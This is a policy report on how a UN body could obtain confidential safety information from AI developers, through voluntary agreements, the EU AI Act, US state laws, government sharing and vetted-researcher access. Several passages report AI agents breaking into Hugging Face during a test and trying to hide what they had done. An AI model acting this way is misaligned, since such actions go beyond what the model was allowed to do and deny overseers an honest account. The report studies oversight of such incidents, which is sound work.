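An access level does not determine an assurance level. An evaluator with AL3 access could test one model thoroughly without ever learning that the company has a stronger one, so the conclusion about the company would still be weak. A UN body should ask for both ratings with every result it receives.

The third proposal comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the participants included staff of frontier developers. They identify seven security risks:

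- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone who has studied it
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to give each of these risks a provisional severity rating for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They then list technical, procedural and contractual protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide each one. They also call for common terms and access tiers, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change.

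The matrix would help a UN body and a developer discuss security item by item. For instance, a developer that refuses to send an incident count on security grounds would have to say which of the seven risks the count creates. But Google supported the project, and all seven risks concern outsiders' access, not the possibility that a developer shows evaluators misleading or incomplete evidence. Hurel and colleagues also limited their study to private evaluators and independent researchers, so their ratings do not account for a UN body's legal immunity or its staff from many countries.

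### Whether developers keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether companies keep voluntary commitments. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024. These included testing models with outside experts, protecting model weights, and sharing information about risks with governments and one another. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the exact wording. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for every indicator those publications showed it had met.

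The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for the security of model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

These scores depend on what the companies published, so they do not prove that the companies broke almost half of their promises. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so the promise about weights made little sense for them. The study shows that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, because the White House created no mechanism to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them and require companies to report it, for example after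 six months.

OpenAI has promised to embed evaluators, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Two months later, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo, one of the evaluators, because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI,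 but Apollo's own announcement includes these limits.

OpenAI therefore delivered something useful, but much less than it had promised. Whether developers keep their promises is now being tested again under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord calls for an independent external auditor at each company. The companies have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

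### The Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The declaration is probably the text that Macron called the Paris Call at the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, though he gave higher numbers of signatories.

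The developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker. It applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and has to be consistent with existing arrangements, so a developer could sign the declaration without giving evaluators any more access than before.

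The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents between companies and governments, among governments, and among companies, but do not include international bodies in that list. They agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Such a mechanism could involve a UN body, but the signatories do not commit to that. The UN Panel might gain more from the signatories' agreement to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. The Panel could use such findings under its present mandate.

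The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. King Charles III had invited technology leaders to Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then arranged confidential talks on a text. Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported. The principles also call for rigorous testing before deployment, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*. They state that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement.

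Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists all the principles, and none concerns giving information to an international body. The foundation says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Sources also disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026) states that none has formally signed. A UN negotiator could quote the principle on transparency to a reluctant developer, but could not rely on it to obtain documents.

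### What a UN agreement should say

A UN body would need a separate written agreement with each developer, preferably on identical terms. There is precedent in the UN system, since the World Health Organization already signs contracts with companies. The UN itself should be the party to each agreement, and every expert who sees confidential material should also sign a personal undertaking.

The scope clause should list the information in an annex, since a promise to share "safety information" would repeat the vagueness that Wang and colleagues criticise. For the incident question, the developer would report the number of serious incidents by severity every three months, including incidents inside the company, even if the number was zero. For the capability question, it would give the result for its strongest model, released or not, against an agreed threshold, with the test conditions, access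 level and time allowed. For the usage question, it would provide yearly figures by country, with their error rates and the amount of added noise. An independent auditor would check a sample of the underlying records on the developer's premises. The developer would have to name any item it withheld and give the reason.

The clause on use should allow the body to use the information only to monitor and report on AI risks. The body could not pass it to a government, a court or another developer without consent. The clause also has to cover AI tools. METR needed AI models to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, and a UN analyst who pasted Anthropic's records into a Google model would give them to a competitor. The agreement should specify which AI tools the body may use and where they run.

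Developers may also ask a UN body or its staff not to work with their rivals. Reuters reported that negotiators had discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A UN body could accept this restriction for the individuals who read raw records, but not for the body as a whole, because it has to compare developers.

The storage clause should leave the most dangerous material (model weights, unrepaired software flaws and full incident files) with the developer, and inspectors would read what they needed there. The UN would hold only counts, test results and short descriptions. In line with the principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend, each person would see only what their task required, through an account that expired when the task ended. The agreement should also set a date for deleting the information and a deadline for telling the developer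 about a leak.

Publication review needs the most careful drafting, because a developer could use an open-ended right of review to delay a report until people had lost interest in it. Fifteen business days would be a reasonable limit, with two days for a warning about a continuing danger. In that time the developer could correct errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets, security-sensitive details or personal data, giving a reason for each passage. As in Apollo's agreement, it could not object to a finding for being unfavourable. If the developer did not reply in time, the body could publish. A neutral reader would settle disputes within a further ten days, and the body would state in the report whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

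The breach clause should bind both sides. If the body leaked a secret, it would have to remove the person responsible from the work and submit to arbitration over compensation. The UN commonly accepts arbitration in its contracts, which would partly answer the objection that a developer cannot sue it. If the developer missed a deadline or supplied false figures, the body could publish the breach after giving the developer a short time to correct it. Both sides should publish the agreement. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that public promises might allow the US Federal Trade Commission to punish companies that break them, though nobody has tested this with the White House Accord.

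No developer will sign an agreement it can never leave, so the agreement would have to allow withdrawal, but it could make the process slow and public. Requiring six months' notice would prevent a developer from ending access the day after a serious incident. After withdrawing, the developer would still have to report incidents that happened before it left, and the UN would still have to keep the developer's information confidential. The body would publish the date of withdrawal and the developer's stated reason.

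### Bargaining power and the cost of refusal

Critics of voluntary access argue that its main weakness is that the developer decides what to show and can stop showing it, and that no drafting can fix this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. Evaluators' experience supports this. SecureBio lost a day and could do nothing about it, METR accepted a narrower scope than it wanted, and METR and Redwood considered the risk of deterring developers when they wrote their report.

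According to thezvi, three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved with that report think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, so they may have a grievance. Their dismissal may also discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. An agreement with the UN body should therefore protect staff who answer the body's questions honestly.

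Defenders of agreements reply that refusing in public hurts a developer. Publicity has had some effect. Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face break-in became known. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord. Reuters found that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators in October moved on from its demand for strict editorial control within about three days. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, though it is impossible to say how much the letter contributed.

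But secrecy does limited damage to a developer's reputation. Commentators criticised OpenAI's November terms within a day, and OpenAI went ahead with them. A developer that is hiding a serious incident will usually prefer a few articles criticising its secrecy to an accurate article about the incident. The damage is smaller still for companies that never promised anything, and no Chinese developer signed the Paris Declaration or the White House Accord.

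A UN body could make it harder for developers to refuse by asking them all the same precise questions on the same day and publishing a table of who answered, who answered in part and who refused. A developer would struggle more to explain a refusal to customers and investors if the others had answered than if they had all refused. The body should therefore approach the most willing developers first and publish the table only once several have agreed to answer. It could then expect fairly regular figures on incidents and use from those companies, and some test results, but it should not expect an agreement to produce the record that a developer most wants to keep secret.

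## Access compelled by law and passed on by governments

Developers have no legal obligation to answer a letter from the UN Panel, but states and the EU can compel them to provide information. The European Commission, for example, can fine a developer that ignores a formal request. A UN body might therefore obtain information from an authority that has already collected it. This works only if the law lets the authority both collect the information and pass it on, and legislators have given much more thought to collection than to sharing.

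### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each company must document how it trained and tested the model and, on request, give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these companies. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

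A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code but Meta did not. Meta must still report incidents under the Act, but without the fixed deadlines.

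Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and anything else needed to judge whether it complies with the Act. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 101, a company that refuses, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion.

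In July 2026 the Commission defined access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its model for their tests. Experts who carry out the evaluations must disclose their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months and keep what they learn confidential. As written, the rules provide far better access than OpenAI gave its four evaluators in November.

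The Commission's scientific panel resembles a UN Panel with legal powers behind it. It has 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They can send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk, which can prompt an evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), they can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer and show them the reply, with due regard for trade secrets.

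Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, is also a member of the EU's panel. The European Commission states that every member of the EU's panel has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Bengio could therefore learn the answer to a question the UN Panel is asking but be forbidden to tell its other 39 members.

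The Commission also cannot collect data solely for the UN body, because an Article 91 request must state its purpose and serve either the enforcement of the Act or the tasks of the EU's panel. It could share only what it had gathered for those purposes.

### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a model built for cybersecurity, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British AI Security Institute, which cannot compel access, had already tested Mythos.

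Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That was at the end of July, days before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The officials did not say how much earlier the companies had told them, or in how much detail.

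The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about the break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

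In early November the Commission asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents they had had and which of them occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

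This is the best evidence so far of what legal compulsion can reveal about incidents. After three months with the power to fine, the regulator that knows most about these companies could not say how many incidents they had had. This is partly because the system is new. A more lasting reason is that a company cannot report an attack that its monitoring has missed, whatever the fine. The office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

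In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet demanded access to either company's models over the break-ins.

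Formal proceedings would help a UN body because they let the Commission make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document, and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. According to an earlier post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), merely asserting a trade secret was often enough to delay enforcement of the Act. The July regulation partly addresses this concern, but only for documents obtained for formal proceedings.

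### Does the Act cover models under test?

The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty.

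A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during the test phase, but does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official, says this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

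The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and a test that reaches another company's servers closely resembles such testing. But the Act defines this testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of models already on the market to assess risks that stem from development. One of the two models in the attack had been released, so OpenAI's duties for that model did not depend on the exemption.

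The testing exemption may not cover models that a company uses only for its own work. A lawyer could argue that an unreleased model that writes the company's software every day has been "put into service", so the exemption no longer applies. A separate exemption, for models developed and used solely for scientific research, would not obviously apply either.

If the companies win, the Act will not require them to report incidents involving unreleased models, even though outsiders are least likely to discover those incidents. The Commission would also struggle to evaluate a developer's strongest model while it remained inside the company, and the capability question is about such models. A UN body relying on European figures would have to state clearly that those figures exclude internal testing.

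### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

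Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. They must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal use developers must disclose.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

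The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The break-in at Hugging Face meets none of these criteria.

The last category might fit. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but OpenAI could dispute whether this showed such a risk. A count based on SB 53 could therefore be zero in a year with several break-ins.

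New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Legislators amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the two have largely the same definition of an incident, permitted redactions and exemption from public-records requests. Penalties under the New York act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

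Neither law is certain to last. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Congress could override both laws.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report large training runs and safety-test results every quarter, but the proposal was based on an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The federal government now depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements and on the White House Accord.

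In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. Amodei also suggested giving evaluators perhaps 60 to 90 days to examine a much stronger model before it helps to build the next one.

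Such a law would let the US government answer the capability question far better than any existing rule does. Evaluators inside the company could see whether it had a stronger model than the one it submitted for testing, and the company could not send them away after a bad result. But the UN would receive the findings only if Congress included a clause on sharing them abroad, which would be easier to do in the first draft than later.

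China requires companies to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Each company assesses its own service and submits the results. Under a national standard from 2025, it has to test the service with at least 2,000 questions, and the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse. The tests mainly cover banned political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so they would reveal little about whether a model could break into a company's network.

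Chinese regulators can also require a provider to explain its service's training data and algorithms and to give technical support for an inspection. However, the 2023 rules on generative AI cover only models offered to the public in mainland China, so they too exclude unreleased models.

### Onward sharing

In onward sharing, the first lawful recipient of confidential information passes it to another body. None of these laws expressly allows an authority to share a developer's secrets with the UN.

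| Law | First recipient of incident reports | Deadline | Other recipients the law names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Regulators in other countries, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
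| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No international organisation |

In the EU, the decisive rule is Article 78 of the AI Act, which obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities must delete data once they no longer need them, so the data may be gone by the time a UN body asks for them. *Recital 167* presents these duties as necessary for cooperation among the authorities themselves.

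Article 78(5) contains the only express permission to send confidential information abroad. It allows the Commission and member states to exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have concluded an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The UN is neither a country nor a regulator. Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, which a lawyer could cite to support sharing with the UN, but it creates no new right to share. Since the legislators named one kind of foreign recipient, a court would probably hesitate to add another.

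A short amendment modelled on EU banking law would solve this. Since 2019, bank supervisors have been able to answer requests for information from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and two other international bodies. The request must be precise and necessary for the body's official task, and the people who see the information must be bound by equivalent secrecy rules. Supervisors may send only aggregate or anonymised data, but the body can read more detailed information on the supervisor's premises. A similar clause in the AI Act would let the Commission send incident counts to the UN body while keeping the full files in Brussels.

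The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the amendment. They changed the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, so another amendment is possible, but it would probably take more than a year.

A quicker route is to ask the developer to waive confidentiality. It can usually do this because most of the confidentiality exists to protect the company. The Commission's reporting form for serious incidents already assures companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission could add a box to this form for developers to tick if they agree to let the UN body receive the incident's date, severity and current status. This would take almost no effort, though a developer would be least likely to tick the box for its worst incident.

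In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to certain American recipients after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. This permission does not cover the internal-use summaries. The legislature could add an international organisation to the permitted recipients, but the federal government might object that the state was conducting its own foreign policy. Relying on published information would be safer. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which anyone at the UN can read.

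California could also send a report to the federal government, which could forward it to the UN. But a federal official who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so CAISI would need the developer's consent or a new law to share one with the UN.

Chinese officials who inspect AI services must keep commercial secrets confidential and may not illegally provide them to others. The word "illegally" means that the state can still approve a transfer, so in practice the Chinese government decides case by case whether to share them. The filing rules give the UN no right to this information, though an international agreement could oblige the government to share certain facts.

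### AI safety institutes as intermediaries

An authority can avoid much of this difficulty by sending its conclusion instead of the evidence. The AI safety institutes are well placed to do this because they already test unreleased models. In November 2024, the institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed an international network. The network, which does not include China, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

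The network has run joint tests to compare its members' methods, but it is not a channel for confidential results. To make it one, the UN body and the institutes would first agree on a danger threshold and a test. An institute would run the test on the developer's strongest model and send the UN body a short form containing the result, the test conditions and a code identifying the model. The UN body would not receive the logs, the prompts or the model.

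The institute still needs permission, because even a test result alone can be a trade secret or a matter of national security. The institutes' agreements with developers should include a standard clause that lets the institutes send these few facts to the UN body. An institute with no legal powers can negotiate such a clause now, without new legislation. However, Article 78 would still bind the EU's member, the AI Office.

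The UN body would also have to trust the institute to report the result truthfully. A government may want to protect a successful national company or exaggerate the danger of a foreign one. It could classify an alarming result and send nothing, so the UN body should record a missing form as "no answer", never as a pass. Two institutes from different countries could run the test together and both sign the form. The British and American institutes have tested the same models before, but sceptical governments would find two close allies less convincing than a pair such as the United States and Kenya. But a developer may refuse to admit a second institute from a country it does not trust.

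This route suits the capability question best. It would help little with the usage question, because testing a model does not show what people in Kenya ask it. The Commission might collect usage figures when it checks how developers monitor their released models, but those figures would cover Europe and fall under the same confidentiality rule.

### Employees who report directly

Sometimes an authority learns of an incident only because an employee reports it. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who handle serious safety risks if they warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to provide an internal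 channel for anonymous reports.

None of these rules lists the UN as a protected recipient. The European rules protect reports inside the company, reports to a competent authority and, under certain conditions, disclosure to the public. An employee may go public if an authority has failed to act within three months (sometimes six), or if the public is in imminent danger. A confidential message to a UN official fits none of these categories, so an employee might be better protected if they told a newspaper. The public-interest exception in the Trade Secrets Directive might still defeat a lawsuit by the employer, but it does not prevent dismissal. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity for trade-secret disclosures would protect the employee.

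An employee who sends a developer's confidential files to a UN body would bear almost all the legal risk. The UN's immunity would normally prevent the developer from suing it for receiving the files, and the UN's whistleblower policy protects only UN personnel. A UN body that invited employees to send it such files would be asking them to take a risk from which it could not protect them, and would give developers good reason to stop cooperating with it.

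The body could safely take a more limited role. Its website could explain which authority whistleblowers can report to with legal protection in each country, and link to the AI Office's channel and the California attorney general. If someone contacted the body anyway, it could decline documents but accept a general lead, such as a suggestion to ask developers about break-ins during training. It could then ask every developer that question, so that none could tell which company the lead came from. Legislators could eventually add the body to the list of protected recipients.

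### Counting incidents through governments

Suppose the AI Office receives nine reports of serious incidents in a year and California receives four. Adding them gives 13, but if three incidents appear in both sets, there were only ten. A UN body that receives only totals cannot detect the overlap. Developers could solve this by giving each incident a random reference number and using it in every report of that incident. The authorities would then send the UN body each incident's number and severity rating. The random number would reveal no secret, but a court might still treat the rating as confidential if readers could guess which company had reported the incident.

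If developers had published seven of those ten incidents, the UN body could report that at least three remained unpublished. It could not name the companies without their consent or a change in the law. It would know nothing about incidents that California's definition excludes, that a European court might exempt as testing, or that the companies failed to notice.

The UN body should publish this figure as a minimum. It would still be more information than anyone outside the companies has today, and the body could start compiling it in 2027 from California's annual report and whatever totals the Commission agrees to release. Somebody would have to examine the companies' internal records to learn whether the true number is much higher. Under present law, the UN cannot do this, but the Commission can if the courts accept its view of the testing exemption.

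## Access for vetted researchers

A UN body can benefit from confidential data without receiving it. An outside researcher can study a company's records under a duty of secrecy and publish the findings, which the UN Panel may then cite like any other research. The lack of a legal power to share secrets with the UN therefore matters much less. But someone has to decide which researchers may see the data, and the researchers need a way to tell whether the company gave them everything.

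The most developed legal model for researcher access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services. The DSA's strictest rules apply to designated platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Legislators wrote the law with social media in mind, but since August 2026 these rules have also covered at least part of ChatGPT.

### An application under Article 40

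Researchers who want public data, such as posts anyone can read, apply directly to the company. A regulator must first vet those who want non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

Each company publishes a catalogue of the data it holds, but researchers may also ask for data not listed there. For example, they can request records of content moderation or the results of pre-launch tests of new features. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, they can also request internal documents.

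*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, summarises the seven criteria that applicants must meet. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure, and may request only the data their project needs. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them, and the researchers must promise to publish their results free of charge.

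*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) explains that a research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose main goal is research, and notes that this can exclude groups that also do advocacy. The UN Panel would struggle to qualify because it reviews other people's research. Panel members with university posts could apply through their universities, and the United Nations University, which has institutes in several EU countries, might itself qualify.

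Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own EU country or in the country where the company has its European base. Only the regulator in the company's base country can approve the application, and for most large companies, including OpenAI, that is the Irish regulator. It has 80 working days to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researchers why it will not, though it can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.

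The company then has 15 days to object, on the grounds either that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. If it objects, it must also propose an alternative. Commercial concerns can justify stricter security, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

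A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. Requesting mediation, choosing a mediator and holding the talks can take up to 65 working days. A request that the company contests at every stage could therefore take almost eight months even if everyone met their deadlines, and the company could also go to court.

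The regulator also decides how the company delivers the data. It may have the company send the data directly to the researchers or put them in a secure processing environment, a system where researchers can analyse data but cannot take copies away. Whoever runs that system must log each user's activity and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply codebooks and records of changes to the data, and it cannot restrict the software researchers use unless the request allows this.

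A reasoned request also creates a legal obligation, which gives the company a basis under the GDPR for sharing personal data. If the data leave the EU, the usual rules on transfers still apply.

The public receives the findings and a summary of the request but not the data, so other scientists cannot easily repeat the analysis. According to the law firm Matheson, the regulator can withdraw access at any time and keeps checking that researchers follow the terms.

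### Results since October 2025

Researchers have been able to apply since the end of October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is an account by two members of one of the first teams to apply. On the day the portal opened, the team requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two people on the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so they were better prepared than most.

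The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026, after finding that the applicants had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they worked at their universities, because their documents were not in a language the regulator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

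Vetted access has a poor record so far, with at most one success in eleven months. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that nobody had obtained any data by then. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk in mid-September, said that regulators had still not approved any applications. However, another source from the same month says that one group, AlgorithmWatch, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries.

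No company has yet paid a fine for refusing a vetted researcher. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). But *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the obstruction concerned public data, which X already sold for $5,000 a month or more.

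X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation free access in time for the Hungarian elections. The Commission accepted X's plan for improvement in July, although the board of national regulators had called it insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. So the law can force a reluctant company to act, but this took more than two years even for publicly visible data.

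### How far the Act reaches AI chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the EU's strictest digital safety rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vetted researchers can request data once OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If the first applications take the full 80 working days, researchers will not get a decision before spring 2027.

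ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most conversations don't involve a web search. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a user who asks for the names of candidates in a local election is probably using the search engine, but one who discusses whom to vote for may not be. The Commission had not published the full decision when the article appeared, so outsiders could not tell how much of ChatGPT it covered.

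Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument for extending coverage to ChatGPT's chat function, because OpenAI has to assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and the chat function could count as one of these. If regulators accept this argument, researchers could ask for data about conversations. Otherwise, researchers might learn what people searched for but not how often ChatGPT helped someone write a fraudulent message.

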